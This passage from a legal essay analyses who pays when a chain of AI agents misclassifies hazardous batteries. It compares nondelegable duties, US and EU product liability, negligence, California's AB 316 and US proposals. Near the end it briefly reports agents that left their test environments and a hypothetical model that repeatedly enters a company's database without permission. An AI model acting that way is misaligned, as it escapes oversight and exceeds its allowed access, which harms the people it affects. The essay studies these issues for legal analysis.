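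American courts would find this solution harder to adopt where they describe a nondelegable duty as a form of vicarious liability, because they would still require a wrong by someone else. A legislature could avoid the problem by requiring software used to perform the duty to meet the standard expected of a careful person doing the same job.

### The battery shipment again

If a court finds that R had a nondelegable duty to classify the batteries correctly, R is liable to the warehouse owner for F's and T's negligence in classifying them, however much or little control it had over either company. R is liable even though its sub-agent found F during the run and nobody at R had heard of T. R also cannot reduce this liability by giving up supervision, which removes the perverse incentive shown in the earlier arithmetic.

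With the same shares of fault as before (20% for R, 30% for F and 50% for the insolvent T), the warehouse owner can recover the full $400,000 from R, even in a state where each defendant normally pays only its own share. R then has to seek reimbursement, and how much it recovers depends largely on what F promised.

| F's position towards R | R recovers from F | R bears |
| :- | :- | :- |
| F promised a correct classification and must cover T's share too | $320,000 | $80,000 |
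| F must pay only its own share | $120,000 | $280,000 |
| F's contract caps all claims at $10,000 | $10,000 | $390,000 |

The duty therefore moves the risk of T's insolvency from the warehouse owner to R. R can manage that risk better because it can have its sub-agent check a freight company's insurance before booking.

If T's staff had been careful and the tool had still returned the wrong class, the court would have to decide whether to compare the result with careful human work. If it did, R would have to pay for the lithium batteries, because the federal rules list them by name and a careful shipping clerk would look them up. If the goods had been an unusual chemical mixture that competent experts might classify differently, R might owe nothing.

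The duty would not make R liable for everything that happened during the shipment. If the carrier's driver carelessly hit a cyclist on the way to the warehouse, R could rely on the ordinary contractor rule, because the accident would be unrelated to the hazard class.

### Would the exception swallow the rule?

Critics could argue that nearly every use of an AI agent involves some danger or some dependent person, so courts would gradually make deployers liable for all their contractors. Courts have extended *Kleeman* beyond the service of court papers, which gives this argument some support.

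The risk is smaller for duties that come from statutes and existing relationships. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe nondelegable duties as rare in English law, and none of the proposals here would cover a firm that hires an outside agent to design a website, compare prices or ship ordinary clothes. The risk is greater for hacking agents and other dangerous work, because courts have no clear measure of how dangerous a job must be to carry the duty. Legislators could list the activities covered, such as handling regulated hazardous materials or testing models for their ability to break into computers. A company could then find out before it started work whether it had the duty.

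### Who should pay for a developer's mistake?

A more serious objection is that a small deployer may have to pay for risks that only the developer can reduce. A clinic with two doctors cannot retrain a diagnostic model or inspect the data behind it. A&O Shearman describes companies that build or use AI applications as a "squeezed middle". They may be liable for negligence to people harmed by the product but unable to recover the cost from the developer of the underlying model.

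Doctors have similar concerns. According to New Law Journal, the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, expects patients to pursue the NHS and private clinicians because product liability law probably does not cover most AI systems. Taxpayers would then pay for many of the claims. In a public survey cited in Bevan Brittan's *AI in healthcare*, 34% would blame the clinician for a problem that AI missed, 24% the hospital and only 6% the technology company. Another 20% would divide responsibility among them. Bevan Brittan supports shared liability because it would give developers a reason to make their products safer.

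A nondelegable duty fits that aim because it gives the victim another defendant without excusing the developer. Pinsent Masons reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. The clinic can reduce some of the risk by choosing a well-tested tool and asking a doctor to review doubtful scans. It can insure against the rest, although Clyde & Co warns that many policies don't make clear whether they cover harm from AI.

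The car owner in *Maloney* could not have found the fault in her brakes either, but it was fair to make her pay partly because she could try to recover the money from the garage. The case for a nondelegable duty is weaker if the deployer has no realistic chance of reimbursement.

### When the contract blocks reimbursement

Contracts can easily remove that chance. *AI in UK Healthcare*, by the NHS support organisation Midlands and Lancashire CSU, reports that procurement contracts usually cover service delivery, performance and data protection, but less consistently cover who pays for harm, who monitors the tool over the long term, and what happens if its accuracy changes. When a contract doesn't cover these points, the risk tends to stay with the hospital. Developers may also cap their own liability in their terms.

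The Contribution Act does not fully solve the problem, because a hospital can claim under it only from someone who is also liable to the patient. A careless developer may be liable. But if the developer took reasonable care and the hospital is liable only because the tool performed worse than a careful radiologist, the developer may owe the patient nothing, and the hospital would then have no contribution claim. The hospital would need a contract in which the developer promised to reimburse it.

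A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's view that an application developer is more likely to owe a duty of care if it has issued updates to deal with risks of harm. That seems to penalise responsible developers and give them a reason to withhold updates, but A&O Shearman thinks the danger of leaving a known fault in place probably outweighs that incentive. Harm would be more likely, and a court might well find the developer negligent for doing nothing.

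Large hospital groups can refuse to buy a tool unless the developer agrees to reimburse them for its mistakes. Small clinics usually have to accept standard terms, and so would a retailer whose agent books freight in seconds. A law that imposed a nondelegable duty on these clinics and retailers should therefore also address reimbursement. It could require companies that sell AI tools for medical diagnosis or hazardous shipping to reimburse customers when the tool performs worse than a careful person would, and it could make any contract term that excludes reimbursement unenforceable. The developer would probably charge more for the tool, but that would spread the cost of its mistakes across all customers instead of leaving it with the clinic or retailer using the tool when it failed.

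## What other law applies when the control test points to no one?

If a court finds that R had no nondelegable duty to classify the batteries, and that F and T were independent contractors, the warehouse owner can still argue that some of the software was a defective product or that one of the companies was itself careless. A court can rule on either argument without deciding whether a program resembles an employee.

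### Defective software

In most US states, a business that sells a defective product is strictly liable for the injuries and property damage the defect causes, even to strangers. Here, the product most likely to count as defective is T's tool. Many courts will call a design defective only if the victim shows that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. If T could cheaply have made the tool ask for more details about doubtful goods, a jury could find the design defective, and the owner would not have to identify a careless engineer.

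The owner would first have to persuade the court that the tool is a product, because these rules developed for physical goods and generally exclude services and information. Abungu (2026) observes in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that courts and policymakers seem increasingly open to treating AI systems as products. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product claims about the design of Character Technologies' chatbot app to proceed, but not claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed.

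T could reply that it sold information. That argument succeeded in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), where two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide. But the court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which pilots use much as they use a compass. A hazard class that F's software acts on immediately is closer to a chart than to a book. F is harder to sue on this basis because it sells a freight service and does not distribute its software.

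In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make some claims easier. A manufacturing defect is normally a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked weld, and the maker is liable even if it was careful. Under this approach, if T had trained its tool on too few examples of batteries, the owner would not need to propose a better design. But T's tool would have the same gap for every customer, whereas a cracked weld affects one unit. A court would also have to decide how much data is enough, and would probably end up asking what a reasonable developer would have collected.

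### Parts that first meet during a run

A special rule covers goods assembled from several companies' parts. Under § 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts on products liability, the supplier of a part is liable if the part itself is defective and causes the harm. If the part is sound but the finished product is dangerous, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in fitting the part into the design. In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court applied this approach to a steel tank built to a customer's specifications for a coffee plant. The tank needed safety devices once it became part of the larger system, but its fabricator did not have to supply them.

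The rule makes sense when somebody designs the finished product and understands how the parts fit together. Nobody did that in the battery shipment, because R's sub-agent found F during the run, and F had connected its agent to T's tool without thinking of R.

The difficulty is greatest when every part works as its maker intended. Suppose T's tool assumes that goods are new unless the request mentions damage, and T's documentation explains this. F's agent never asks about damage because most of F's customers ship new stock. R's batteries are customer returns, and some are damaged, so stricter shipping rules apply to those. The tool gives an answer that would be correct if all the batteries were new. T and F can each show that their own software worked as designed.

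The owner might argue that D substantially participated in the integration, because D's model chose F. It would be hard to call that participation in the design, since D had no part in this combination. R looks more like the assembler, but R did not sell its shipping system, and American product liability applies mainly to sellers.

The US Supreme Court went a little further in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a maritime case about equipment that needed asbestos parts from other companies. The Court held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires a part, the manufacturer has reason to know that the combination will probably be dangerous, and users are unlikely to realise this. That duty could cover a developer whose agent cannot work without a particular hazardous tool, but it would not cover D, whose model works with thousands of tools and requires none of them.

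### The European directive

The European Union has settled some of these questions by statute. Hennis (2026) explains in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that the revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers, who are liable without proof of fault when a defect causes harm. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. If a country is late, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Judges would have to apply the older national law, reading it in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

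Victims still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court will presume some of these unless the defendant proves otherwise:

- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
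- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the point is likely.

The last presumption could matter a great deal in a chain of agents, where a victim may be able to show that one program probably failed but not how.

The directive also covers components, including software and connected digital services. If F's agent counts as a product and F approved its connection to T's tool, F is liable for a defect in the tool that makes the agent defective. Suppose the fire burned a warehouse worker, whose losses came to €100,000. With T insolvent, the worker could recover the whole sum from F without showing that F controlled T's staff.

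R could be in the same position as F, because a company that develops a product for its own use can also count as its manufacturer. It is less clear whether F's agent would then be a component of R's system. Under the directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection just by making it technically possible. D could rely on that, but R would have more trouble doing so, because its own software made the connection while doing a job R had given it.

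The warehouse owner would still get nothing under the directive for the $400,000 of goods, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. Hennis gives a similar example, in which a sales team's agent wrongly merges two customer records and destroys one customer's history. The directive doesn't cover that loss either, because the data was for work.

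Hennis concludes that European liability "follows control". That is true only if control means control over the product, rather than the ability to direct the work on the day of the accident, as in the employment test. Under the directive, a manufacturer controls a product if it approves the components or can still send updates. A company becomes a manufacturer itself if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

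### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act creates duties but leaves compensation mostly to other laws. It distinguishes a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from a deployer, which uses a system under its own authority. The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Hennis explains that a deployer can become the provider under Article 25 by putting its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

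Software that screens job applicants is generally high-risk, but an agent that books freight for a retailer probably is not, so most of these duties would not apply to R. The Act also fits run-time delegation poorly. A provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with the companies that supply its tools and components, and an agent that finds a new tool mid-job has no time to negotiate one. The Act could still help some victims indirectly. If a provider breaks a safety requirement and someone suffers the kind of harm the requirement was meant to prevent, a court applying the directive would presume a defect.

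### Choosing, configuring and supervising an agent

Negligence is the most flexible alternative because it covers services, unsold software and business losses such as burnt stock. The owner would have to point to something that people at R, F, T or D should have done differently. R's most likely mistakes are choosing an unsuitable model or freight company, configuring the agent badly, and failing to supervise it.

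Configuration is probably R's weakest point, because R let the sub-agent ship batteries without human approval or a list of vetted carriers. But the owner must also prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the fire. If F would have been on any sensible list, the lack of a list did not cause the fire.

Supervision matters more once a firm has had a warning. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a 2023 case in which New York's highest court upheld a negligent supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The court emphasised that the bank knew, or should have known from the employee's past behaviour, of a special risk of fraud. The owner could similarly use earlier shipping errors by R's agent to argue that R knew or should have known of the risk.

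Firms should also expect mistakes to spread. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* warns that later agents may treat an earlier agent's error as fact and act on it irreversibly before anyone reviews the chain. It argues that legal duties should follow from an organisation's choice to let an agent act without prior review, which R made even though it did not choose T.

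The standard of reasonable care is still unsettled, so official guidance may influence courts. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published by its Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, is one of the most specific guides. It advises firms to limit an agent's access and autonomy in advance, define checkpoints for human approval, test and monitor agents, and prepare the people who use them. The framework is voluntary and gives victims no new claim, but an expert witness could cite it as evidence that a human checkpoint was a known and practical precaution.

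R could not avoid liability by proving that other retailers also let their agents ship batteries unsupervised. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboat owners lost cargo in a storm after failing to equip their tugs with working radios that would have received the forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that an industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

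### When the behaviour itself is evidence

Proving that a company developing AI was careless can be very hard. Ramakrishnan points out that the leading companies employ much of the available expertise, and that many independent testers used to work for them, may still own their shares, and depend on them for access to models. A victim may therefore struggle to find a competent expert who is willing to testify.

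Writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* in 2026, Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing a rule from product liability. In many states, an obvious malfunction is enough evidence of a defect for a case to reach a jury. Ramakrishnan would extend this rule to negligence, so that a victim who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned could go to trial without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury would be allowed, but not required, to find for the victim.

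The proposal includes two definitions of a malfunction, and courts could adopt either or both. One is behaviour that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a comparable person did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort. The other is behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or outsiders.

American courts let juries infer negligence from some accidents, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*. One version requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks control is a poor indicator of whether a developer was negligent, and prefers the version based on whether such accidents usually result from carelessness by companies like the defendant.

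For the battery shipment, the rule would help the owner most against T. Federal regulations list lithium batteries by name, so a tool that misclassifies them violates a very clear expectation. The owner would gain little against D, because the sub-agent's choice of F was not obviously flawed. In the version where T's tool assumed the goods were new, it is hard to say that any single program malfunctioned. The rule works best when the harmful behaviour is shocking in itself, as when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer.

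### California's AB 316 and the unforeseeable accident

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) presents the statute as part of a trend towards holding the people and companies behind an agent accountable.

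The statute still lets defendants offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and the victim still has to prove every part of the claim. R could not tell a California jury that its sub-agent acted alone, but it could argue that a careful retailer would not have expected this mistake and that F and T were more to blame. The statute also leaves open how several developers in a chain share liability, a gap that Srinivasan's allocation rules would fill.

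Foreseeability may therefore become the main point of dispute. Victims will describe the risk broadly ("the agent might mishandle dangerous goods"), while defendants will describe the precise sequence of events and call it a freak accident. Abungu argues that courts should take the broader view in cases against developers, because unpredictability results partly from "abstraction choices", which are decisions to make a system more capable or efficient even though this makes it harder to understand and predict. A developer that made such a choice should not benefit in court from the resulting unpredictability.

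Foreseeability matters at three stages of a negligence case: whether the defendant owed a duty, whether it broke that duty, and whether the harm was too remote from the breach. Abungu would change mainly the first stage. Judges would hold as a general rule that developers of highly autonomous agents can foresee physical injury from malfunction, misalignment (an agent pursuing aims its developer did not intend) or misuse. Juries would still examine the particular facts at the later stages, so a developer might not be liable for a bizarre accident. Abungu would keep existing law where it already favours victims.

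The claim that opacity is a choice is only partly convincing. D could not have built an equally capable model whose every decision its engineers could explain, because nobody knows how. But D chose to sell the model for use in agents that act without supervision, and that choice is enough to support a duty. A bigger limitation is that Abungu confines the proposal to personal injury, so it would help the burned worker but not the owner of the burnt goods.

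### Who gave the instruction?

US officials have so far preferred existing law to new rules. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they had wills of their own. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports his comparison to a tool that does as someone says, where nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson added that where companies had described systems escaping human control, audit trails later showed the systems carrying out instructions.

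Commentators disagree about whom these remarks put at risk. Hennis notes that Reuters read them as being about developers that instruct agents, while PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) applies them to businesses that use agents. Hennis thinks they cover whoever gave the instruction, often the deployer's own staff. On that reading, R is responsible for telling its agent to ship the returns. But the instruction did not mention F or T, and a principle about tools that follow instructions is of little help when the agent chose the method.

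The UK taskforce instead links greater autonomy to a greater chance that the developer is liable. Both positions can be right in the same case, because R's instruction explains why the batteries were shipped and D's design explains why the sub-agent could engage a stranger without asking. But the taskforce describes only a tendency, and a victim would still have to show that D was careless in allowing that much autonomy.

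Ferguson's remarks do not bind a court, and private victims cannot sue under the consumer protection statute the Commission enforces. His remarks may have more effect through investigations. Zweifel-Keegan cites reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR over their safety controls and incidents in which agents left their test environments.

### The remaining gap for developers

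Developers are the hardest companies to hold liable under current law. Rossini (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for developers. Product liability often does not cover a model that a company was only testing internally, as OpenAI was before the Hugging Face break-in. Negligence law gives limited protection against purely financial loss. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, and the company spends heavily to investigate. Tort law generally does not compensate the company for that expense, and the federal hacking statute requires intent.

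Ramakrishnan would fill this gap with a new duty to take care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Developers both create an agent's dispositions and deploy it, and many have publicly promised governments to guard against such behaviour. The duty would be narrower than a general duty to prevent financial loss, which could make a programming teacher liable for a pupil's later fraud.

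Congress is considering broader changes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. Law professor Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Trahan's bill would do the most to close that gap, but it could also make D pay for a fire that R was much better placed to prevent.

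### Compared with the control test

| Route | Does the victim recover? | Does the company that could have prevented the harm pay? | What must the victim prove? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Control test | If the controlling firm or the careless contractor can pay | Often, but a firm can avoid liability by giving up control | A right to control the work, and a tort by whoever did it |
| US product liability | If the seller of the defective software can pay | Usually for a flaw in one part, rarely for a bad combination | That the software is a product, and that a defect caused the harm |
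| EU directive | Individuals can, but not for business property | Usually, including for components the manufacturer approved | Defect, damage and causation, with help from presumptions |
| Negligence | If a careless firm can pay | Yes, if the victim can show what it should have done | Duty, carelessness and causation |
| Negligence with Ramakrishnan's rule | If the developer can pay | More often, because more cases reach a jury | A clear malfunction instead of direct evidence of carelessness |

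For the warehouse owner, negligence is the best of these routes against R and F, and product liability is the best against T. Since T is insolvent, the owner may recover no money even by winning against T. The control test would give the owner a better claim only if F directed T's staff.

Like the control test, negligence can create bad incentives. It can discourage a firm from looking for dangers, because a firm that has seen a warning is easier to blame. Ramakrishnan considers this especially harmful for the most advanced AI, since society depends on developers to discover what their models might do. Very large claims can also encourage risk-taking. A developer with $2 billion that expects to owe $5 billion has little more to lose, so its owners may gamble on a risky new model that could save the company.

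Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators allow extra damages when a developer has harmed someone and either failed to investigate or disclose the incident or did not hire independent auditors. After a catastrophe, directors who had neglected such audits could be personally liable. Ramakrishnan doubts that even these measures would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' precautions before anyone is hurt.
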